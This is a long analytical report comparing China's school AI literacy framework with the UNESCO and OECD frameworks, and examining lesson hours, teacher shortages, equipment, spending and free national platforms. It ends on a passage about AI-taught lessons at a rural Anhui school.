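Two international frameworks came first. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its framework in 2024. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission released a draft of theirs in May 2025 and the final text on 18 June 2026. Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft.

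China's framework looks a lot like UNESCO's *AI competency framework for students*, a guide for putting AI into official curricula that aims to prepare pupils as responsible users and co-creators of AI. UNESCO's framework has four dimensions and twelve competencies, spread over three levels called understand, apply and create. China's has four dimensions, twelve indicators and three stages, which Xiong Zhang summed up as "experience, understand, create". China's two values indicators, putting people first and sustainable development, are also close to UNESCO's values. The preface to Taiwan's *臺灣中小學教師與學生 AI 素養框架* (2026), a framework approved in April, describes UNESCO's core value as "human-centred" and lists human rights, inclusion, fairness and sustainability as UNESCO's priorities.

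The Taiwanese framework cites UNESCO and the OECD as its foundations. The mainland ministry mentioned neither organization in its order or in its official's explanation, and presented its framework as one with "Chinese characteristics". Its drafters very probably knew the UNESCO text, but the only evidence for this is the resemblance between the two texts.

The OECD and the Commission organised their framework around how pupils engage with AI, create with it, manage it and shape it. Each competence combines knowledge, skills and attitudes. Ethics is part of every competence, whereas China makes values a separate dimension and lists it first. A separate heading makes values harder for a school to overlook, but it also makes it easier to cover them in one lesson at the start of the year and spend the rest on using chatbots.

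The OECD and the Commission divide progress into basic, intermediate and advanced levels, whereas China sets requirements by stage of schooling. China's method is simpler for officials who plan by grade, but it fits less well where AI lessons are new, since a tenth-grader who has never had one must still meet the senior high requirements.

All three frameworks hold people responsible for what they do with AI. The OECD and Commission say more about choosing not to use it. According to Rowe, pupils should learn when not to use AI and recognise that refusing can be a responsible choice. The final version also gives more weight to wellbeing. It says pupils should set healthy limits and understand that AI systems are not human and can't replace care or relationships. China's ministry also warns against overdependence and wants pupils to decide which tasks to give to AI, but its concern is with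 their judgement. None of the twelve indicators is devoted to wellbeing, and the official who explained the framework did not mention children who treat a chatbot as a friend.

Fairness also has a somewhat different meaning. Rowe lists bias, transparency and accountability among the topics pupils should discuss, which largely concern how AI systems treat people. The Chinese official spoke of fair access, unequal opportunities to use AI and the digital divide. Pupils may still discuss bias when they learn about AI's limitations, though the ministry did not single it out.

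The frameworks also differ notably on building AI. UNESCO devotes one of its four dimensions to designing AI systems, and the OECD and Commission have "Shape AI", which deals with how human values go into them. China has no indicator for designing or building a system, although senior high work on innovation could include it. This is odd, given how many of its showcase schools have pupils do this. The ministry wants pupils to consider what AI means for national strategy as well as for their own lives, and it wants the technology to be "safe and controllable". Rowe's account of the OECD and Commission framework does not mention national strategy.

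The international version suits China's poorer counties better than China's own in one practical respect. Some of its sample activities teach ideas about AI offline or with very simple equipment. The Chinese ministry tells provinces to provide suitable AI tools for each stage, and pupils at a school without them would struggle to practise any of the four skills.

### What Chinese scholars think of it

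Chinese scholars have commented warmly in the official press. Zheng Qinhua of Beijing Normal University welcomed the decision to put values first, because it makes human development the purpose of AI literacy. Zheng also argued that schools should teach the four dimensions together, through problems that require pupils to consider how AI's involvement changes their understanding, their choices and the consequences. A 2026 commentary from 人民网, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, is titled *壹时评：AI素养进课堂，不只是多加一门课* ("Bringing AI literacy into the classroom is more than adding another course").

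Cai Ke gave the most specific praise. Cai told Tang and Liu that schools can't control how pupils use AI for homework, and that a ban may lead pupils to hide it. In Cai's view, the framework replaces the question of whether pupils may use AI with more useful ones: how much they may use, who judges the result, and how to keep a record of the process. That reading is generous, because the ministry's order contains no scale of permitted use. The indicators help teachers discuss these questions with a class, but teachers still have to decide how much AI pupils may use.

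Party and state newspapers are unlikely to publish sharp criticism of a new ministry document, and academic journals need more time, so some of the best material for a critical assessment predates the framework. In *新一代人工智能教育的内涵要义、行动框架与实践进路*, Wang Lin, Huang Jingbin and Zhong Zheng (2026) complained that AI education in schools centred too much on knowledge and that its courses were fragmented. They also found weak teaching staff, outdated content, too few opportunities for practice and unbalanced assessment standards.

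The ministry has answered the first two complaints fairly well, at least on paper. Only two of the twelve indicators cover knowledge, and the three stages give course writers a sequence to follow. Regular revision could help with outdated content, but a definition can do much less about the shortage of capable teachers. Most pupils will need to evaluate a chatbot's answer more often than they need any other AI skill, and teachers who have never learned to do this will find it hard to teach. The ministry has so far told provinces to train capable teachers without saying how many they need or by when.

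## What pupils are taught and for how many hours

Pupils who get only the AI lessons their city or province requires will spend at most about 1% of their school time on the subject. The minimum varies because the Ministry of Education left class hours to local governments. The ministry set out what to teach at each stage in a guideline it issued eighteen months before the literacy framework.

### The 2025 guideline

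The guideline on general AI education dates from May 2025. Xinhua's *China advances AI curriculum to cover full basic education* (2025) describes a tiered system that leads from basic awareness in primary school to practical innovation later. A more detailed summary, the Australian Department of Education's *China’s approach to AI Education in Schools* (2025), divides the goals into cognition, skills, thinking and values. The table covers the first three.

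| | Primary | Junior high | Senior high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Try out smart devices and meet basic ideas such as speech and image recognition | Understand the logic of AI, including the basics of machine learning and how data and algorithms interact | Understand generative AI and its effects on society, in areas such as smart cities and national security |
| Skills | Use simple tools, try visual programming and practise handling data | Apply AI to real problems in projects and build simple intelligent agents | Build simple models and use AI tools in projects that combine several subjects |
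| Thinking | Reason logically, break down tasks and compare AI with human behaviour | Analyse a need, match a technology to it and evaluate the result | Connect technical principles, system design and effects on society |

Under values, junior high pupils should weigh risks such as misinformation from generative AI. Senior high pupils should consider "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's control over its own AI, and balance innovation against ethical risks. The Australian summary lists almost the same values for primary pupils as for junior high pupils. This may be a copying error, because one of those values, appreciating AI's strategic role, is an odd goal for six-year-olds.

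The four areas match the literacy framework's four dimensions, but the ministry's 2025 guideline puts much more emphasis on building things. Primary pupils are meant to program, junior high pupils to make agents and senior high pupils to make models. The framework requires none of this, so a school that follows the guideline closely will teach more engineering than its pupils need to count as AI-literate. The two documents may become more alike, since the ministry and its partners promised in the Action Plan to keep improving the guideline.

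### Finding room in the timetable

A school can teach AI as a separate course, within another subject, across several subjects or after school. The Action Plan encourages cross-subject teaching and after-school sessions.

Shanghai has a separate local course called "AI Fundamentals" (人工智能基础). Tianjin has launched one with much the same name, according to Wu (2025), in *Wu Xili*. Beijing lets schools choose between a separate AI course and AI lessons within information technology, science, general technology, practical activities or labour education. Hangzhou's schools can also teach the year's AI lessons in a single week, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Hangzhou makes AI classes compulsory in schools amid nationwide push*.

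A separate course is the easiest to inspect because it is listed on the timetable. Lessons inside other subjects are easier to arrange, but it's harder to tell what they add. Guangzhou's education bureau, for example, ties its senior high requirement to the AI module already in the information technology course, so some of those pupils may be getting little extra teaching.

Cross-subject lessons also make it harder to distinguish teaching about AI from teaching with it. In *北京市全域推进人工智能通识教育* (2025), Huang Chao and Li Jianguang described a class at Pinggu No. 11 Primary School in Beijing that was reading a text about a kitten. The children typed sentences about the kitten's mischief into an AI program, which generated pictures from them. One pupil said this made the lesson more interesting. The children also learned a little about AI if the class went on to ask why the program drew something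 that wasn't in the sentence, but otherwise they only used it to illustrate a reading lesson.

### What pupils do in the lessons

At the primary division of Beijing's Ritan Middle School, Huang and Li watched fifth graders make faces at a camera while a program labelled each face "happy", "angry" or "surprised". The teacher also talked to the class about using AI safely. This is a typical "experience" lesson, which needs no programming. A teacher can easily use it to show a limit of AI, because the program will label a child "angry" even if the child is only pretending.

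Fourth graders in Minhang, a district of Shanghai, use generative AI to produce text, pictures, mind maps, slides and code. They also make a hand-gesture recogniser, a speech recogniser and a simple translator. These activities are part of the district education college's AI Fundamentals course. In July 2026 the college published a tender for the course's materials and software, *“人工智能基础”课程资源与活动（2026 年）*.

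The college specified how the software for such projects should work. For the gesture program, pupils collect pictures of hand signs and sort them under labels. They start the training, follow its progress on the screen and test the model on new pictures to see how often it is right. They can then add or delete pictures and train it again. None of this requires coding. To turn the trained model into a working program, pupils can drag blocks of instructions into place or describe what they want and have an AI write the code.

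This is supervised learning, which the literacy framework does not name until junior high. Minhang's children therefore practise it about three years before they have to explain it. That seems a good order, since a fourth grader who has watched a program confuse two signs because the pictures were poor already knows that bad training data can cause mistakes.

The seventh graders' course starts the same way, but pupils also generate music and video. They make another gesture program, then build a chatbot they can talk to and an "intelligent companion" that combines image recognition, speech and generated pictures.

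The college also set the amount of computing each pupil must have. A fourth grader gets at least 20 text requests in the unit on generative AI and 50 image recognitions for the gesture project. The allowances total 294 requests, or about ten per lesson. Seventh graders get 392. These amounts are enough to finish the projects but not to experiment for long. By default, pupils can log in only from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. on school days.

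The supplier must give each school at least 50 printed handbooks, or 4,100 copies for the 82 schools with fourth graders. The college expects about 22,000 primary pupils to use the platform, so unless the supplier prints more than the minimum, about five children will share each handbook, and many schools will have little more than one class set.

The senior high pupils at Ritan also worked on face recognition, but they first learned how the algorithms work and then tried to write a program that checks people in by their faces. Their teacher, Wang Yuying, said the school might use pupils' programs on campus. Huang and Li don't mention any discussion of whether a school should collect its pupils' face data. A class that skipped this question would miss the part of AI literacy that the ministry lists first.

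Some places write their own material around local life. Quzhou, a city in Zhejiang province, has a junior high course on AI in the city's industries and a senior high course on AI and the digital economy, according to the Shandong institute's bulletin. In Shanghai's Huangpu district, schools choose between two parallel versions of the AI course. He Li, who heads the district's education college, described a very unusual result of such teaching in *黄浦区教育学院院长何莉* (2026). After learning about functions in mathematics, an eighth grader wrote a program to solve problems with them, and a video about it drew two million views.

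### How the hours add up

Shanghai's required AI course comes to 60 class hours, split equally between grades 4 and 7. Minhang district's tender covers 30 class hours in each of those grades, and Huangpu district has developed its course for the same two. GMT8 Press' *Shanghai schools are offering AI courses* (2026) confirms that the course runs in grades 4 and 7 across the city. The Reuters report credits Shanghai with "at least 30 hours of annual teaching on AI skills per grade", which would come to 360 hours over twelve years if that meant every grade.

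Each class hour is a 40-minute lesson, so 60 class hours are 40 hours of teaching. Reuters may have seen a newer plan that extends the course, but Minhang's contract runs until July 2027 and covers only those two grades. Schools can still teach AI in other grades, in information technology lessons or their own courses.

Beijing's curriculum outline also includes the city's eight class hours a year, according to *Beijing schools to launch AI classes* (Yang, 2025). Hangzhou's minimum is ten, according to the city government's *Hangzhou to roll out AI general education across all primary and secondary schools* (2025).

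Guangdong's rules are more complicated, and the two published summaries differ on junior high. Both give six class hours a year for grades 1 to 4, ten for grades 5 and 6, and one lesson a fortnight for grades 10 and 11. For junior high, Shenzhen Daily's *Guangdong launches comprehensive plan for AI education in schools* (2025) reports one lesson a fortnight, whereas the Australian Department of Education gives ten a year. Shenzhen Daily is perhaps more likely to be right, since Guangzhou also requires fortnightly lessons in grades 7 and 8, but the totals below allow for both figures.

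Any estimate of AI's share of school time depends on an assumed total number of lessons. *上海市中小学2025学年校历* (2025), the Shanghai education commission's school calendar, covers 40 weeks, including public holidays and exams. If a pupil has 30 lessons a week for 35 of those weeks each year, the total over twelve years is 12,600 lessons.

| Place | Minimum class hours | Total over twelve years | Share of all lessons |
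|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 30 in grade 4 and 30 in grade 7 | 60 | 0.5% |
| Beijing | 8 a year | 96 | 0.8% |
| Hangzhou | 10 a year | 120 | 1.0% |
| Guangdong | 6 a year at first, rising to one lesson a fortnight; none in grade 12 | About 110 or 130 | 0.9% or 1.0% |

Older pupils usually have more than 30 lessons a week, so the true shares are probably a little lower. Even Hangzhou's 120 lessons would fill only four school weeks, and Shanghai's would fill two.

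The ranking could be misleading. Shanghai comes last, but its pupils get their lessons in two blocks, which leaves time to train a model, find out why it fails and improve it. That kind of project is harder in Beijing, where eight lessons are spread over the school year, possibly across several subjects. But a Shanghai pupil who takes the course in seventh grade could finish school five years later without another required AI lesson, and much of what they learned about particular tools would be out of date.

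Cities can also require more hours than their province does. Guangzhou requires three class hours a term in grades 1 and 2 and one lesson every two weeks from grade 3, which adds up to about 117 class hours by the end of grade 8. Guangdong province's minimum adds up to between 64 and 79 by then.

There are few figures to compare for the poorer western provinces. Gansu doesn't seem to have published a minimum number of lessons. Newsgd's *Chinese cities roll out AI curriculum in schools* lists Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province, among the cities with hour requirements but doesn't give the figure. A big provincial capital is also a poor guide to rural Gansu.

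The twelve-year totals are also projections, since no child has had twelve years of these lessons. Beijing's requirement began in autumn 2025, so a pupil who leaves senior high school in summer 2030 will have had five years of lessons totalling 40 class hours, equivalent to roughly a week and a half of school.

### The academy and an ordinary school

Beijing New Talent Academy is the best-equipped school that Reuters described. It has more than 2,000 pupils on a 30-acre campus, with coding workshops, flight simulators and the football-playing robots. Its staff have written their own curriculum in AI, robotics and programming, and the school has developed a classroom AI model with features borrowed from popular Chinese systems. Posters urge pupils to build a virtual world in five minutes by "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary words and letting AI write the code. The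 13-year-old app builder has used this method or similar tools to make a homework-submission platform and a secondhand marketplace, and pitches ideas to real investors.

Tianzheng Primary School in Nanjing, the capital of Jiangsu province, is closer to what most families can expect. Its younger pupils get at least six AI lessons a term and its older ones at least eight, according to Ziniu News in *新学期，南京娃的课表上新了* (2026). The school takes its materials from a district app and the free national education platform. Ordinary schools rarely appear in the news, and even Tianzheng is somewhat better placed than average, because it belongs to a district pilot scheme and had tried out AI teaching before the course began.

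State schools in Beijing, where the academy is, also rely on shared materials. Huang and Li reported a first batch of 160 sets from the city, each containing a video of about 15 minutes, a teaching guide and an activity sheet. A teacher with no background in AI can manage a lesson with one of these sets, but it leaves pupils much less room for their own ideas than the academy does.

The gap in equipment is huge, but it matters less for AI literacy than for engineering. The academy's headmaster, Liu Wei, told Reuters that only a small minority of its pupils would become AI scientists or engineers, and that for the rest the aim was to make AI an everyday tool. Pupils can learn to use AI that way without a humanoid robot. A class with one screen and a good teacher can practise checking a chatbot's answers, which is closer to the ministry's definition of literacy than most of what the academy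 showed its visitors.

### Do schools teach the hours?

Nobody seems to have published a survey or inspection that counts how many schools teach the required hours, though there are plenty of official claims. Zou (2025) reported in *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* that more than 1,400 schools in Beijing would provide the lessons from autumn 2025, and Wu put the number of pupils covered at 1.83 million. Jiangsu went further a year later, with the slogan that every school offers its new course, every class has it and everyone learns it, as Jiangsu News reported in *江苏中小学人工智能通识课怎么上* (2026).

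That report appeared on 2 September, at the start of term, when hardly any pupils could have had more than a lesson or two. Zou's article likewise described what schools were going to provide. These claims are good evidence that the governments ordered the lessons and that schools put them on timetables, but they don't show how many lessons took place.

Actual timetables vary a lot among the Nanjing schools in the Ziniu News article. Kelihua Middle School has taught AI to all its seventh graders every week since 2020, for 32 class hours a year. Youfu Xijie Primary School has an AI lesson every two weeks. Jinling Hexi School teaches AI to grades 3 to 6 in the first week of each month. Kelihua is one of the ministry's AI education bases and Jinling Hexi is a provincial model school, so schools without such status may well teach less AI.

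A school can fold AI into other subjects, or it can keep the AI course on the timetable and use the time for something else. Ted Mo Chen of ClassIn, which sells education technology, told Reuters that few of the schools he had visited had integrated AI into the curriculum effectively. His company gains if schools feel they need help, but Chinese officials report similar difficulties. The Shandong bulletin lists teachers without enough expertise, a lack of standards for course content, and uneven equipment as problems in Zhejiang, one of China's richest provinces.

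AI lessons compete for time mainly with examined subjects. There are no figures on how often mathematics teachers take over AI lessons, but Guangzhou isn't the only place to reduce AI requirements around exams. Guangdong's provincial minimum covers grade 9 but not grade 12, and the Shenzhen Municipal Education Bureau leaves grade 9 flexible. Shanghai chose grades 4 and 7, both well away from the entrance examinations. This is sensible if schools wouldn't actually teach AI lessons scheduled in an exam year. It also means that the oldest pupils, who could understand the most about generative AI, have some of the weakest guarantees of being taught it.

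The content also dates quickly. Zheng Xudong complained in China Education Daily in December 2025 that much of the engineering is obsolete before anyone has turned it into a lesson. Zheng wants schools to start with applications and work down to the underlying science and mathematics, which change far more slowly. He Li, who faces the same problem in Huangpu, would focus on teaching pupils to ask good questions, judge answers and act ethically.

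Zheng and He Li are both right that a course shouldn't be built around particular tools, but their proposals would produce quite different lessons. Zheng's suits older pupils better, because a nine-year-old can't follow much of the mathematics behind a neural network. He Li's is closer to the new literacy framework, which the ministry has since warned schools not to reduce to a checklist of skills.

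Minhang plans to keep revising its lessons. Its supplier must update the existing materials for all 60 lessons, and the software must work with at least five Chinese AI models and let the district swap them. The college opened the bids on 11 August 2026 and wanted at least 15 lessons ready by the end of that month and the rest by February 2027.

Revision won't help if pupils are bored. Zheng says that in the most common kind of lesson children try out AI products, and thinks the novelty wears off after one or two such lessons. A child who pulls faces at a camera in second, fourth and fifth grade will have had all the required hours but learned very little from the later ones.

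## Teachers, equipment and money

Teachers hired for another subject, often information technology, usually teach the AI lessons. Nobody seems to have published a national count of AI teachers or an official estimate of how many China needs, but officials and researchers agree that there are too few. In a November 2026 article on China Education Daily's website, Liu Sannüya, Hao Xiaohan and Zhou Zihe wrote that most schools have no place for AI in their organisational structure, so it has to be taught as part of information technology or practical activities. They also complained of a lack of earmarked funds and too few incentives for teachers who take on the subject.

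### Who teaches AI

The clearest evidence comes from Tianjin, a large port city near Beijing, which began requiring 30 class hours of AI in grades 4 and 8 in autumn 2025. The city's education research academy surveyed schools in the compulsory years, and 74.9% of the answers mentioned a shortage of teachers, more than any other problem. Gao Shuyin of the academy reported the result in China Education Daily without saying how many people answered or whether they were heads or teachers. Gao added that existing teachers lacked AI knowledge and systematic training.

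Tianjin is using its existing teachers for the AI course rather than waiting for specialists. Every school must name one person to run the course and form a team from information technology, mathematics, science and other subjects. Teachers of Chinese and physics also take AI classes. The city gives teachers complete unit plans, slides, short videos, assessment tools and a standard five-step lesson that starts from a situation and ends with reflection. It trains "seed teachers" itself, districts train everyone who teaches the course, and schools organise joint planning and lesson observation. Work on AI lessons can also help a teacher's case for promotion.

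Gao thinks a teacher with no background in AI can manage comfortably with these packs. That is probably true of the planned part of a lesson, but less likely when a fourth grader asks why the program mistook a cat for a dog, because the answer depends on the pictures the class used. A teacher of Chinese may well be better than a programmer, though, at showing a class what is wrong with a chatbot's essay.

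### How many teachers China needs

China's primary schools had 2.63 million classes and 6.46 million teachers in 2025, according to *2025年小学教师减少13.19万 多地加快推进小班化教学* (林, 2026). If every class had eight AI lessons a year, as the city of Beijing requires, schools would have to teach about 21 million lessons. A specialist teaching 15 lessons a week for 35 weeks would cover 525 of them, so primary schools would need roughly 40,000 full-time AI teachers, or 0.6% of the present workforce. One lesson a fortnight would require about 88,000 teachers.

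Those are small numbers for China, but some schools have too few classes to occupy a full-time AI teacher. Qixi Township Central School, in the mountains of Zhejiang province, has six classes and 72 pupils. At Beijing's rate it needs 48 AI lessons a year, less than a tenth of one specialist's work, and no county is likely to create a post for that. Putting one AI teacher in each of the 180,000 schools for the compulsory years would take far more people than the lessons require. A small school has to retrain someone already on its staff, share a travelling teacher with its neighbours or bring in the lessons by video.

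Falling pupil numbers may not free up teachers for retraining, because local governments are first moving surplus primary teachers to junior high schools, which are short of staff. China had 131,900 fewer primary teachers in 2025 than in 2024, and 林 describes places where primary schools have more than they need.

An Xuehui wrote in China Education Daily in April 2026 that China has enough teachers by its own staffing standards, but too many are in the wrong places or subjects. Counties get teaching posts according to how many pupils they have, so a rural school can be over its quota and still lack a teacher for a particular subject. Qixi, for example, has 72 pupils in six classes, which would justify four or five teachers at the national primary average of about 16 pupils per teacher. A school in that position can't easily hire an AI teacher even if the county finds the money.

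To find AI teachers, Yunnan, a poorer province in the south-west, will press local governments to reserve some of their state-funded teacher training places for information technology and science each year, according to China Education Daily. It also wants to recruit openly, retrain teachers from other subjects and bring in part-timers from universities, research institutes and technology companies. It aims to train about 100 leading AI teachers and 50 head teachers as examples to others. The first state-funded students will need several years to qualify, so retraining will have to supply most of the teachers Yunnan needs by 2030.

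### What the Action Plan orders for teachers

In the April 2026 Action Plan, China's Ministry of Education and four other national bodies set out several tasks concerning teachers. Some were under way by late November.

| Task | Progress |
|---|---|
| Write AI literacy standards for teachers | No national standard seems to have appeared. Guangdong has its own framework. |
| Train all teachers, with different training for different jobs | The ministry launched the training on 10 October. |
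| Develop assessment tools and encourage large local assessments | An assessment of teachers' digital literacy covered 19 provincial-level regions, but it probably began before the plan. |
| Add AI to degree courses for future teachers | The ministry announced a reform of these courses in September. |
| Add AI to the teacher qualification examination | This is still a stated aim. |

In 2025, before the Action Plan, the ministry had already promised to revise its professional standards for teachers to make digital and AI literacy core abilities, as Shen Jiliang and Yan Nairui noted on China Education Daily's website. Without a finished standard, trainers have no shared idea of what a teacher should be able to do by the end of a course.

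Several hundred thousand school heads and teachers had completed special training in AI by July 2026, according to ministry figures in China Education Daily. China has 15.77 million teachers, including those in kindergartens, so the share was between 1% and 6%. The new training is supposed to reach the rest. Wang Lei, head of the ministry's department for teachers, told China News Service that it would combine online study with in-person classes. The national training programme will run model courses, and provinces, cities, counties and schools will pass the training down. Wang also said the ministry wanted "every teacher who needs it" to be able to improve. "Full coverage" could therefore mean that every teacher can take the training, a much easier goal than having every teacher finish it.

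The opening session was mostly about using AI to teach. Teachers, heads and local education directors showed how AI could help with preparing lessons, teaching, assessing pupils and running schools, the state broadcaster CCTV reported. The ministry's online platform now has an AI section where a teacher can describe a lesson and get a worksheet, or see which pupils haven't understood a topic, according to China National Radio. Wang promised that the in-person classes would explain what AI is, what it can do and what its limits are. Teachers need that knowledge most to teach AI literacy, but the launch gave it little attention.

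The ministry also plans a scheme for 10,000 AI literacy "pioneers". Spread evenly, they would number three or four for each of China's 2,895 counties and districts. They could make a difference if they spent their time helping other schools, but the ministry hasn't said how it will choose them or where they will work.

Adding AI to the teacher qualification examination will have little effect by 2030, whenever it happens. Only people entering the profession take the examination, and primary schools will need fewer new teachers as enrolment falls. Nearly everyone who teaches AI in 2030 already works in a school or will qualify within the next couple of years. On 6 November, as registration opened for the December interviews, China National Radio still described AI in the examination as something the Action Plan called for.

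### The assessment of 530,000 teachers

The largest source of figures on Chinese teachers and AI is a report released at a conference in Hangzhou on 12 May 2026. It is probably the annual report on the digital literacy of primary and secondary teachers for 2025, which the conference's collected papers list among that day's publications. The report assessed 530,000 teachers in 19 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, according to *More educators embrace AI as a teaching aid* (Zou, 2026).

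In the survey, 14.77% of the teachers used AI tools every day and 3.41% had never used them. The remaining 82% used them less than daily, which could mean several times a week or once last year. AI built into teaching platforms was the most popular kind, used by 82.68%, while 76.2% used general chatbots and similar models. About four in five said AI saved them time preparing lessons.

The teachers' use of AI was mostly shallow. About a third used it only for simple help, and another third used it for particular parts of a lesson. Fewer than one in five used it throughout their teaching.

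The sample is large but may not be representative. Zou doesn't explain how the researchers chose the teachers or the 19 regions, or how much of the assessment tested skills rather than asking teachers about themselves. If schools with good equipment were more likely to take part, or keen teachers more likely to respond, the figures would be too high despite the large sample. Two decimal places also make them look more exact than they are. Most teachers probably have tried AI, because only a very lopsided sample could turn a minority into 96.6%, but the figure for daily use is less reliable.

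The claim that the gap between city and countryside is narrowing has weaker support. Urban and rural teachers differed by less than five percentage points on 13 indicators, but Zou doesn't name these indicators or say how many others there were. Showing a trend would also require earlier figures, which the report may contain but the article doesn't give. Region seems to matter more than the urban-rural divide. More than 90% of teachers in the east had a positive attitude to AI, compared with a little over 70% in the centre and west. An average for all rural teachers can hide this difference because it includes village schools in rich coastal provinces.

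Even a perfect sample would show little about who can teach AI. A teacher who uses a chatbot every day to write worksheets gets practice in giving it instructions and perhaps in catching its mistakes, both of which are in the ministry's literacy framework for pupils. But that teacher may not know how a model learns from examples, and could find it hard to plan a lesson in which pupils discover this for themselves. Another teacher who never uses a chatbot might teach that lesson very well with a set of photographs.

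Tianjin's survey is much smaller and covers one city, but it included questions about the lessons themselves. Together, the two results suggest that China can have nearly all its teachers using AI and still be short of people to teach the subject. Zhao Yixin, an executive at the technology company Huawei, complained at the conference that pupils were using AI while many teachers still explained it with slides.

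### What the spending figures measure

Reuters found that authorities had committed at least $31 million in a year to AI equipment for classrooms, training and teaching platforms. That is about 16 cents for each of the 198.5 million pupils. The consultancy iResearch put all spending on digital education in 2025 at just under $83 billion, nearly 2,700 times the $31 million.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The Reuters total adds up AI contracts with public buyers that reporters found in just over 100 procurement documents, so it is a minimum. The iResearch figure is an estimate for the whole digital education market, which normally includes computers, networks and ordinary software as well as AI. That market may also include universities and private customers, but Reuters doesn't give iResearch's exact definition. Dividing $83 billion by the number of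 schoolchildren gives about $420 each, but this average means very little when the market may include so much besides schools.

Reuters also quotes iResearch's finding that generative AI made up 46% of AI education procurement, which is a share of what buyers spent on AI, not of the $83 billion.

The true amount for AI in schools lies somewhere between $31 million and $83 billion, probably much closer to the lower figure. The contracts Reuters found averaged about $300,000 each. If every county and district signed one contract of that size in a year, the total would be nearly $900 million, or between $4 and $5 per pupil. This is only an illustration, since reporters are more likely to find large contracts and a rich district may sign several, but it shows that the real figure could easily be many times higher than $31 million and still be far below $83 billion.

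None of these sums measures spending on AI education alone. A smart blackboard for mathematics lessons counts as AI equipment, and it can cost far more than worksheets on how a chatbot works.

The Action Plan doesn't provide a budget. Local governments must pay for most of its measures, and the five bodies encourage them to buy services and to seek contributions from universities, companies and the rest of society. Liu, Hao and Zhou want provincial governments to take the lead in finding more money. That would help poor counties more than leaving each to look for its own sponsors.

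### Free lessons on the national platform

The government's main way of addressing unequal resources is a free online platform, which opened in 2022. It has more than 178 million registered users and averages 52 million visits a day, according to the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Education Digitalization Unveils Its "Progress Report"* (2026). These figures also cover university students, job seekers and pensioners, and one person can visit several times a day. The platform offers more than 130,000 items for primary and secondary education and over 60 software tools. By July 2026 it had more than 1,000 AI courses.

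In May the ministry released a series of materials for general AI lessons in schools. Its educational technology centre also has a ready-made AI course. In 2026 the centre opened one category of a national teaching competition only to teachers and schools that use the course, according to a notice from Guangdong's education department. Local authorities add their own materials. Futian, a rich district of Shenzhen, has uploaded AI toolkits for all 19 school subjects.

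A teacher in a remote county can therefore use much the same lesson plan as one in Shenzhen, for free. CCTV reported in July that all primary and secondary schools, including the smallest village teaching points, now have an internet connection. This removes one of the simplest reasons for not teaching AI. Some rural schools take lessons together with a partner school in a city.

Even when a school is connected, a class may have only one screen, at the front, and pupils can't practise questioning a chatbot by watching the teacher do it. The ministry counts more than 90 million instances of teacher training on the platform, or nearly six for every teacher in the country, but the total covers several years and every subject. There is no count of how many AI lessons rural schools have taught with the platform's materials.

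### Pilot schools and companies

Pilot schools can save others a lot of work, because a course that has been taught to pupils for a year is more useful than one that has never been tried in a classroom. A national alliance for AI education in schools, which the Shandong education research institute described as a network covering seven regions, could help spread such courses. But if officials choose pilot schools that already have good staff and equipment, the first effect will be to give those schools more of both.

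In autumn 2025 a provincial charity project for small schools in Zhejiang picked Qixi, a school with 72 pupils, as a pilot, and every pupil in grades 4 to 6 got a device, according to the news site Huanqiu. The school also uses an AI blackboard, made by the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek, that can graph functions and rotate geometric figures. So even a school this small can be well equipped if someone decides to equip it. But Zhejiang is one of China's richest provinces, and the blackboard is for teaching subjects other than AI.

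Companies supply much of the equipment and, increasingly, the training. Alibaba told Reuters that its open AI models and its Cloud for Youth programme give pupils direct access to AI tools and lessons, but it gave no figures for how many use them. Huawei, which calls its approach "teachers first", has built a platform where teachers can practise using AI and is working with Zhejiang Normal University to include AI in the training of new teachers.

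These offers can be both generous and good for business. Children who learn on one company's model may keep using it, and a school that has built its lessons around one system will find it expensive to switch. Minhang district in Shanghai guards against this by requiring software that works with several models, but a small county may lack the staff to write such a contract or the budget to get suppliers to accept it.

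Firms also stand to gain more from some kinds of lesson than others. Using AI in every subject requires devices, software and computing all year, while an hour spent finding errors in a chatbot's answers requires hardly any of these and may leave pupils less keen on the product. At the Hangzhou conference, Zhao Yixin of Huawei, which sells AI to schools, said that AI wouldn't replace teachers, "but teachers who do not use AI may be replaced". Sobhi Tawil of UNESCO argued at the same conference that more of the money should go on the abilities of teachers and pupils instead of the pursuit of algorithms and devices. The shortage of AI teachers supports Tawil's argument.

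### Rich cities and rural counties

The measures so far will probably narrow the gap in lesson materials but widen the gap in teaching, at least for the next few years. This judgement is based on how the measures work, since nobody seems to have tracked AI lessons county by county.

Free materials help most in schools that had none, but training passes through several levels of government before it reaches a village. Futian district has held more than 80 workshops and is writing its own AI framework for teachers, with 43 points to observe. A district like this can add to each national course, while a poor county is more likely to pass the course on unchanged to teachers who already cover several subjects. Most part-time teachers from universities and technology companies also live in large cities.

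Computing power could widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor districts. Every request to a generative AI system costs money, so how much pupils can practise depends on what their district can afford. Under the Action Plan, the ministry is to build a national computing service for education, and provinces are encouraged to supply computing for AI in schools, but the plan doesn't set a date or an amount. If these measures gave every pupil free requests, they would help poor counties more than most of the equipment that governments are buying.

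Yunnan will be a good test of whether a poor province can find enough AI teachers. Its plan requires one AI lesson a week in grades 4 and 7 and at least eight a year in every other grade. That adds up to roughly 150 class hours over twelve years, about one and a half times Beijing's minimum. Officials can adopt such requirements quickly, but finding the teachers takes much longer. Funan County Qinqing High School turned to AI for lessons because it was short of teachers, and schools like it now have to find someone to teach AI as well.

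## AI that teaches and monitors pupils

At Funan County Qinqing High School in rural Anhui, AI does much of the work of a subject teacher. Schools elsewhere use AI to analyse how pupils behave in class, write, exercise and feel. National policy encourages both uses, which depend on collecting a lot of data about children.

### An AI-taught lesson

Headmaster Yang Tianliang described Qinqing's lessons to Reuters. Chinese AI models, including Alibaba's Qwen and others from ByteDance and Z.AI, generate the text, pictures, videos and interactive material, and each pupil then follows a personalised class on a tablet. When a pupil gets stuck, an AI agent asks questions instead of giving the answer. The school has also added small-group projects so that its 4,000 pupils interact more with one another.

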